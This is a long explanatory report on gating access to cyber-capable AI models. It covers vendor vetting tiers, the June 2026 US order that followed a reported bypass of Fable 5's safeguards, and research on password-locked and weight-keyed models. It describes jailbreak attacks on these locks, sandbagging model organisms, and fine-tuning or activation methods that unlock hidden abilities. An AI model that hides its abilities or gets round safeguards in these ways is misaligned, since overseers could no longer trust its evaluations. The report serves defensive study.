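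Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with large organisations. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, so fixing their software first would protect the most people for each grant. But it also expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the best security tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. The October revision partly answered the complaint by opening Mythos to individuals for defensive work.

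Researchers who work alone still can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Many of them look for flaws to earn bug bounties, and proving that a flaw is serious can mean writing an exploit. Defense Access can help them check a flaw, but Anthropic puts exploit development in the next tier. Anthropic's strongest reason for excluding them is probably that an organisation can supervise its staff and is easier to hold responsible. But some of the most skilled people in the field have no employer to vouch for them.

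In December, Anthropic said heavy demand was making Red Team reviews take longer than the two-week target. Both companies also warn approved users that safeguards may still block legitimate work. A block during an incident can be damaging, because the analyst may have only hours to work out how an attacker got in.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. A testing firm outside the United States that wants Anthropic's highest tier must go through a review involving the American government, even if every system it tests is in its own country. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including foreign ones.

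The companies defend vetting mainly by arguing that security skills are dual-use. OpenAI also says it wants trusted defenders to have the best models before attackers use comparable ones at scale. If attackers get such models within a year, defenders still waiting for approval lose much of the benefit. But a vendor that approved everyone would give attackers the capability immediately. Neither company has published enough to show whether it balances these two risks well.

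### What outsiders can't measure

Most of the published figures concern the benefit of access. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2026), reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic said the totals were likely an undercount because they came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

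Outside experts have checked a small part of this record. In an earlier update on open-source software, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Six independent research firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them. About 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated, so it evidently tends to exaggerate severity.

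Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that, despite its partners' discoveries, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By June it had concluded that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The figures also can't show how much of the benefit depended on restricting the model. The same organisations might have found the same flaws if everyone had had access to the model, though attackers would have been using it to look for flaws too.

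Independent data on how much misuse the lock prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks would be more useful for judging it, but neither company appears to publish any. Outsiders don't know how many people have applied for each tier, how many the companies refused or how often they withdrew access for abuse. The FAA, which is independent of DJI, collected and regularly published drone sightings, though these were an imperfect measure of how well DJI's geofence worked. The AI companies hold nearly all the relevant records on their own programmes.

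An independent auditor could review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how much legitimate work the safeguards block. The companies may already have these requests, because they keep many customers' data. With the companies' permission, the auditor could also apply for access under false identities to measure how often the vetting approves people it should reject. It would be harder to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent, because an attacker whom one vendor turns away may get the same help from another model.

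## The June 2026 order to block two AI models by nationality

Anthropic normally decides who may use its models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the US government overruled it. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

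### From the order to its reversal

The order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent it as a letter. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported in News Times (2026) that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

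Lutnick relaxed part of the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

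The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about access for other Glasswing partners, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had the model. The government evidently kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended.

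### Nationality as a condition of access

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A vendor may know a customer's email address, payment card and apparent location, but none of these shows citizenship or permanent residency.

Business customers are even harder to sort by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee or contractor may reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or an autonomous agent. The vendor receives a request with the company's API key and may know nothing about the person who caused it. To comply, the vendor would have to rely on each business customer to check its own staff, and perhaps the staff of its own customers.

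A vendor can't gate access on information it doesn't have about its users. The second letter used a criterion that Anthropic could check. It named the organisations that could use Mythos 5, and it expressly allowed their foreign employees to use the model, along with Anthropic's own. Anthropic already vetted Mythos customers one by one, so it could start restoring access as soon as it had the list.

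The list of organisations may also have addressed the government's concerns better than checking individual users' passports, which would reveal little about a company's ties. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

With several months' notice, Anthropic might have adapted its security programme's identity checks to test the nationality of Fable 5's users. But Fable 5 was a product for hundreds of millions of people, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February suggest that many foreign users would have passed as American. Anthropic never tried such a check, so the episode provides no evidence of how many foreign users it would have stopped or how many Americans it would have locked out.

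### An "is informed" letter

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern specific counterparties, and the department often follows them with public rules. It had never issued one as broad as the letter to Anthropic.

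Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

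Both grounds are open to challenge. The 2018 Act sets out a process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, also asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

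The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the order applied to every foreigner, including Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis, but says that using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement "is without precedent". Chinese users can easily pose as customers from other countries, which the department might have given as a reason for covering all foreigners, but they can also pose as Americans.

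### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code, so it isn't obvious that the vendor has exported anything. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, had for years told cloud companies that this kind of service was generally outside its rules.

In the first of three advisory opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that companies letting customers run programs on remote computers are providing a service, not shipping anything to the user. These companies therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. Anthropic would have had to ask in order to comply with the June order without shutting everyone out.

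The second opinion, from 2011, dealt with cloud companies' foreign IT staff. According to Nixon Peabody (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that employing them did not make a cloud provider a "deemed exporter" of its customers' data. The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case most similar to a hosted AI model. In its example, a foreign user runs an application on an American server without downloading it, and BIS found that "there is no export of software".

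The opinions leave the government some room to argue its case. The 2014 opinion adds that there may still be an export of technology in such a case. The 2009 opinion says a provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An official could argue that a model that explains how to exploit a software flaw is giving the user controlled technology as well as computing power. Mayer Brown's analysis suggests a difficulty with that argument. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter didn't say which controlled items the two models were needed for.

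Congress was already considering a bill to extend the law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips in other countries' data centres. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reported at the end of July that the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote.

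Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. The bill also might not settle the question for AI models. The think tank IAPS, in its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for controlling rented computing power.

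A court might have settled the matter sooner, because on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and said the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

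Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and the department can make the same argument again. An order that lasts less than three weeks can seriously harm a customer and still end before a judge reviews it.

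### How dangerous was the bypass?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit.

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

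Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

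Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Within four days of the order, more than 100 security specialists and company leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). They argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also present. Some signatories presumably wanted the model back for their own work, but the government could have tested his claim about other models and rebutted it in public.

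The government still had some reason to be cautious. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, so even a small bypass raised the question of whether somebody would find a larger one. Anthropic itself says that somebody will probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It had also spent months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

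But this argument supports restricting the model for everyone, or fixing it. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and the order as written would not have restricted the American's access.

Some observers suspected another motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic specifically or came from extreme hawkishness on national security.

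### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic described several changes when it announced the end of the controls on 30 June. The most concrete was a new safety classifier, which the company trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

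The company also made commitments for future models. It would:

- give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic conceded. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that in his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitments and left the department free to impose restrictions again.

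Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any new way of checking nationality. The company closed the reported bypass with a classifier that treats American and foreign users alike, and foreign users then regained access to Fable 5. It is less certain that the department changed its position because of the classifier. Over the same two weeks, the department had also received the experts' letter and questions from Congress and had been sued, while European officials were complaining that they depended on decisions made in Washington.

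### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government also influenced access to a new OpenAI model that month, without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company's new flagship would go first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the group had about 20 members.

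OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). If so, OpenAI still granted access itself, but it needed the government's approval for each customer.

OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement. It said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step towards a wider release. CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. Chief executive Sam Altman described the process as a "collaborative back and forth".

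An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for the government to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described companies' participation as voluntary. Quartz noted that a government-curated customer list went beyond this framework. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the Commerce Department had just forced its main competitor to withdraw two models, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

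In both cases the government could act quickly because the vendor already had a working gate. Anthropic shut off users around the world within hours of receiving a letter, which no developer could do with an open-weight model. A vendor that builds a gate to keep out attackers also gives its government a control it can order the vendor to use, whether or not the vendor agrees with the reason.

Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complied with the June order even though it believed the order didn't meet that standard. Both companies are American and chose to cooperate, so neither case shows how much control the US government would have over a vendor that refused or was based in another country. There is also no public evidence that the 18 days of controls prevented an attack.

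## Experiments with passwords in the prompt

In the access programmes that AI companies run, a server checks the customer's account before the model answers. Researchers have also tried building the check into the model, so that the unlock key is a secret string in the user's prompt. In some experiments, the attacker can only send prompts. Others let the attacker change the weights, which makes most of these locks much easier to open. Success against the first kind of attacker is therefore weak evidence that a lock would withstand the second.

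### Training a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the technique in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test audits, not to sell access. They compared hiding a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. Few natural examples of hidden abilities were known, so the researchers created some, which also let them know exactly what each model could do.

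They started with a strong model and a weak one, and collected both models' answers to the same kinds of problem. They then trained the strong model to give the strong answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate the weak model otherwise. In notation, the training set is

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(p + x + p,\ y) : x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

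Here $x$ is a problem from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $p$ is the password and $y$ is the answer the model should learn to give. The weak model $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ supplies the answers in the first half of the set, where the problems appear without the password, and the strong model $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ supplies those in the second half, where the problems include it.

The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts with weak answers, 80 per cent contained a wrong password, so the model learned to respond only to the right one.

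The researchers locked models on four main tasks:

| Task | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,837 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | 12,500 |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | 15,439 |

The "7B" and "1B" give the number of weights in billions. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

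### How much training reopened the models

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password, to represent an attacker who can change the weights but doesn't have the key. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise than a whole program.

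Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. In one experiment, the researchers gave each subject its own password, then trained the locked model on demonstrations from a single subject. Performance on the other subjects usually recovered about as well as if the demonstrations had covered all of them, though results on multiple-choice questions varied. Unlocking also spread between coding and mathematics in a model locked on both. A vendor that sold a separate password for each skill therefore couldn't rely on the skills staying separate once customers could train the model. Even before this training, separate passwords worked less well than a single password, giving higher scores when the password was missing and lower scores when it was present.

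Recovery was incomplete or slower in four cases:

- On the task of explaining code errors, reference explanations left a large gap. The model may have found them hard to imitate, because demonstrations from the strong model nearly closed the gap.
- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability. Adding more demonstrations didn't fix this.
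- With no demonstrations at all, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It recovered most of the ability on both coding tasks but worked poorly for mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.
- Very small models that had the lock from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards. They too opened eventually.

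The results with poor or missing demonstrations are mildly encouraging for locking an expert skill, since an attacker who lacks the skill may have no correct examples of it. They are less reassuring because they varied between subjects.

### SudoLM and the medical key

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using a password to control access. For example, a model might refuse the public's questions about prescription drugs but answer a licensed doctor who has the password. The password is ten random tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. It goes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question.

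The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers to each restricted question, one detailed and the other a refusal. The model learned to prefer the detailed answer when the prompt contained the key and the refusal when it didn't.

This method was tested on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Some versions locked all medical questions, and others locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. The medical versions correctly chose whether to answer or refuse at least 99.7 per cent of the time, and the author versions did so 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

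The lock did little harm to the models' other abilities. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 for a model that had ordinary medical training and no lock. Its MMLU score fell from 65.2 to 63.9 per cent, but ordinary medical training alone lowered it to 64.3.

Liu and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, in which someone who can only send prompts guesses the key. They tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. This is a weak test because Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token keys, so 30 guesses were very unlikely to find the right one. The researchers didn't report trying to jailbreak the models or remove the lock by fine-tuning.

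A leaked key is a more realistic danger. Every authorised user has the same string, and it works for anyone who copies it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key could leak and that a fixed key is inflexible. Since the model learned to respond to one string, the vendor would presumably have to retrain it to change the key, and every honest customer would need the new one. A vendor that hosts the model could avoid handing out the string by having its server add it to approved customers' prompts, so that access would depend on the customer's account.

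### Locket and paid features

In Locket, by He, Duddu and Asokan, the server attaches refusal adapters according to the client's account, so the prompt needs no secret string. The paper compares this method with password locks on four skills: mathematics, writing SQL database queries, summarising text, and general knowledge.

The experiments assume that customers can only send prompts, though an attacker may first practise on a local copy of the locked model. They leave out fine-tuning attacks because customers of the hypothetical service have no access to the weights.

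Locket refused consistently, and every locked skill scored zero in the main tests. Unlocked skills usually stayed close to their original level. The largest loss was 7 percentage points, when mathematics in the Llama 3 model fell from 28 to 21 per cent. That test locked both general knowledge and SQL, and the general-knowledge questions include some mathematics. A lock on dangerous virology could easily do similar damage to ordinary virology, which might matter more to customers than a slightly worse maths score.

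The researchers also attacked the locks with four automated jailbreaking methods, which got past the password locks in 12 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, skill and method, but past Locket in no more than 5 per cent. They counted any response without a refusal word such as "sorry" as a successful attack, even if the answer was wrong, so the figures may overstate how much ability the attacks unlocked. Their password-locked models refused openly when the password was missing, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues' models gave poor answers.

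A 5 per cent failure rate would matter little to a company selling a maths feature, but it would be much more serious for a dangerous skill, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one good answer.

Password locks also interfered with one another. When the researchers locked both mathematics and SQL in one model, it still scored 35 per cent on mathematics without the password, compared with 40 per cent before they locked it. Locket kept all four original skills locked at once. With six or seven locked, some locked skills remained slightly usable, and the score on one unlocked skill dropped by 15 percentage points. Locket also worked on a model with 70 billion weights, but the jailbreaking results come only from models with 7 or 8 billion.

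According to He and colleagues, customers can't share a Locket password because Locket doesn't use one. Customers can still share an account, as the resellers of access to Claude did on a large scale. The vendor can at least watch for unusual activity and close the account without changing the model.

### A different LOCKET and a lock with several keys

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a system with nearly the same name, LOCKET (LoRA-Oriented Control via Keyed Entry Tokens), that does use a key in the prompt. It protects personal information in a model that an organisation has fine-tuned on private records. If the prompt begins with a valid key, a small routing component selects an adapter that can reveal the information; otherwise, it selects one that hides it. The component chose the right adapter every time in tests on models with 1 to 8 billion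 weights.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume an attacker who can send any number of prompts but can't obtain the weights or adapters. A stolen key works until the organisation revokes it. The organisation can then issue a new key without retraining the main model or either adapter, which is an improvement on SudoLM's fixed key. The system isn't designed to stop an authorised employee from misusing a valid key.

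Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, gave one model separate keys for general questions, coding and mathematics. In tests on two models, the right key unlocked useful answers to at least 91 per cent of prompts, and a wrong key did so for no more than 10 per cent. If there is no valid key, the serving software returns a block message without querying the model.

Khan states that this protection depends on the vendor keeping the keys safe and preventing anyone from bypassing the serving software. The evidence is also preliminary, because Khan used only models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and 20 examples from each of three standard tests. The lock made the models about 40 per cent slower, though more efficient software might reduce the slowdown.

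### Later tests of password locks

The 2024 experiments left open whether larger models would be as easy to unlock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked two versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. "Sandbagging" means hiding an ability by underperforming on a test. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

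One locked model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller Llama model on many tasks. The other, Oak, hid only its skill at hacking exercises. Oak's password was indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four. A separate team received these two models and three harmless ones, without knowing which were locked.

The auditors first tried prompting the models and measuring their internal activity, with a limit of 160 person-hours. They judged only one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. Training was much more effective. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both locked models. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, and the researchers did so after the game.

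The models stayed locked after demonstrations of tasks on which they weren't underperforming. In the 2024 experiments, unlocking did spread from one subject to others, but the demonstrations came from locked subjects, which may explain the difference.

Someone who has the weights can also defeat a lock without fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, unlocked eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights by altering their internal activity as they ran. This recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions, with no training. Results for coding varied more from model to model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports recovering hidden abilities without changing the weights,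 in the cases where its theory predicted success.

Le and colleagues' method failed against locks strengthened by circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of restricted material. But when He and colleagues added circuit breaking to a password lock on mathematics and SQL, the model still scored 38 per cent on mathematics, almost as high as with no lock. Its general-knowledge score, which should have been unaffected, fell from 53 to 43 per cent.

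Some password locks have resisted fine-tuning better. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested two password-locked Mistral models and found that ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability. Average scores after fine-tuning ranged from 18 to 39 per cent, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, and most varied widely between runs. The fine-tuning demonstrations came from MMLU and may not have matched the locked subject, which could partly explain the low recovery.

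Prompting alone worked better on these models, reaching about 58 per cent on one and 51 per cent on the other. A vendor therefore can't assume that a lock that withstands one round of fine-tuning will also withstand prompts. Circuit breaking didn't reliably stop fine-tuning either. On one of the two circuit-broken models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested, fine-tuning raised the score to between 55 and 58 per cent.

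### When the vendor sells fine-tuning

A password lock can be useful on a hosted model whose weights customers can't change. The vendor can keep the key on its server, limit repeated attempts and screen requests with separate classifiers. Jailbreaking remains a problem, and results from He et al. suggest that a password lock protects poorly against it. The vendor has to check accounts anyway, so the password may add little security.

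The lock is much weaker once customers can fine-tune the model, because the locked ability is still in the weights. The original training only taught the model when to use it. Further training on good answers can teach the model to use it by default, without the password.

A fine-tuning service carries this risk even though the weights never leave the vendor's computers. A customer might unlock a capability by accident, for example if a software company trained a coding-locked model on its own programs without knowing that the model had a lock. Screening the training data for harmful content might not help, since correct answers to ordinary coding problems look harmless.

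The vendor could offer fine-tuning only on models that never had the restricted ability, or only to customers who already have a grant for it. It could also test each fine-tuned model on the locked skills, without the password, before the customer can use it. This should be easier for the vendor than for Taylor and colleagues' auditors, because the vendor knows which skills it locked and how well the model performs with the password. But if the vendor tests only a few skills, it could miss others that fine-tuning has restored.

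A safer choice is to keep the lock outside the part of the system that customers can train. Account checks and separate classifiers keep working whatever a customer does to its copy of the model, though the classifiers can make mistakes. The vendor could also attach Locket's refusal adapters after the customer's training, but He and colleagues didn't test whether the adapters would still work on a model that had been trained further.

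## Experiments and proofs on locks in the weights

A vendor that publishes a model's weights can't put an account check or a classifier between the user and the model, so any lock must work inside the downloaded file. Password locks are usually too weak because a little fine-tuning can open them. Researchers have since moved the key from the prompt into the weights, tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail, and left dangerous material out of the training data.

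### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues call their June 2026 design a Tiered Language Model. Its key rearranges about 5 per cent of the weights by swapping parts of the network at different depths, without changing any of the values. Each swap exchanges either two attention heads, which relate each word in a text to the others, or two neurons. The published file is the public model, and the swaps turn it into the keyed model.

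A developer can't add this lock to a finished model. When the researchers made random swaps in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on a general-knowledge test fell sharply. The layers of a trained network depend on one another's exact arrangement, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable weights, $S$, learn only from the keyed model's errors. The remaining 95 per cent, $\bar S$, learn from both models' errors in equal measure:

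$$g_S = \nabla_S\,\ell_{\text{key}}, \qquad g_{\bar S} = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\bar S}\,\ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\bar S}\,\ell_{\text{key}}$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text, and $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. The public model contains the movable weights, but training can reduce its error only by adjusting the other 95 per cent, so the model learns to depend less on the part that will change later.

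In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95 per cent and trains the movable weights on the private material, using the keyed arrangement. Those weights are still part of the public model, so changing them could damage it. The training objective therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}(\theta_S) + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_S)$$

The first term is the keyed model's error on the private material. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for how far the public model's predictions have drifted since the first stage. The penalty uses only public text and doesn't directly train the public model to conceal anything, so the researchers had to test whether the private material leaked.

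The main experiments trained both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubled the computation in the first stage. In separate runs with a small model, the researchers updated the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps. This worked almost as well and added about 5 per cent to the pretraining computation. With the lock, the public model needed about 6 per cent more steps than an unlocked one to reach the same quality.

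The key is small enough for a vendor to email to an approved customer. It takes up about 13 kilobytes for a model with 650 million weights, and the researchers calculate that a model with 100 billion weights would need a key of about 266 kilobytes.

One file can also have several keys. The researchers built a model with separate keys for German, Turkish and Spanish, in that order, and gave users at each tier the keys for that tier and all lower ones. Adding a language did little harm to the earlier ones. A vendor could use this design for tiers like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but couldn't move a customer back to a lower tier.

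### What the key hid

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights on English web text, then locked a different ability in each test:

| Locked ability | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million | Predictions of Spanish text improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | A judge model preferred its answers over 85 per cent of the time | About 15 per cent |
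| Facts about 400 invented people | 180 million | Recalled every fact | Recalled none |

Each invented person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Alice, for example, was a 42-year-old doctor who enjoyed swimming and earned $83,472. No two people shared a profession, hobby or salary, so the model couldn't work out one person's details from another's.

The researchers then attacked the model that had memorised these biographies, first as someone who had the weights and half of the biographies but no key. They fine-tuned the public model on those 200 biographies for up to 100 passes, and it still recalled nothing about the other 200. It did no better than two comparison models that had never been trained on any of the biographies.

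In the second attack, the researchers used only part of the key. They tried 100 random selections of swaps at each size. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90 per cent of the swaps, so stealing half the key would be almost useless.

In the third attack, the researchers looked for the movable weights by size, because private training leaves them slightly different from the rest. A simple detector found them with an F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) of about 54 per cent. It didn't show how to rearrange them, but the researchers warn that a stronger attack could use its results to narrow the search.

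### Facts are easier to hide than skills

Knowing Alice's salary doesn't help anyone guess Bob's, so training on half the biographies could expose the other half only by recovering information already in the weights. The training didn't expose the other half, which is good evidence that the public model doesn't leak isolated facts under this attack.

General skills are different, because practice on some problems helps with others. A student who works through half the exercises in a chemistry book can usually solve many of the rest. The researchers tried their attacks only on the biographies, so they didn't show that an attacker would struggle to reteach the public model Spanish or a dangerous skill.

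One of their own results suggests that teaching the locked model would be easy. It learned the 200 biographies it was given about as fast as the comparison models did, so the lock didn't make it harder to train. The keyed model learned to follow instructions within 500 training steps on a public dataset. An attacker could presumably train the public model on the same data with a similar amount of training.

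El Feghali and colleagues contrast their results with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who unlocked password-locked models with a few demonstrations. But Greenblatt and colleagues had locked skills such as coding, so the results aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would lock the same skill in both ways and count how many examples an attacker needed to recover it. If recovering the skill from the Tiered Language Model took as many examples as teaching it to a model that had never had it, the lock would protect as well as leaving the skill out, and approved users could still use it.

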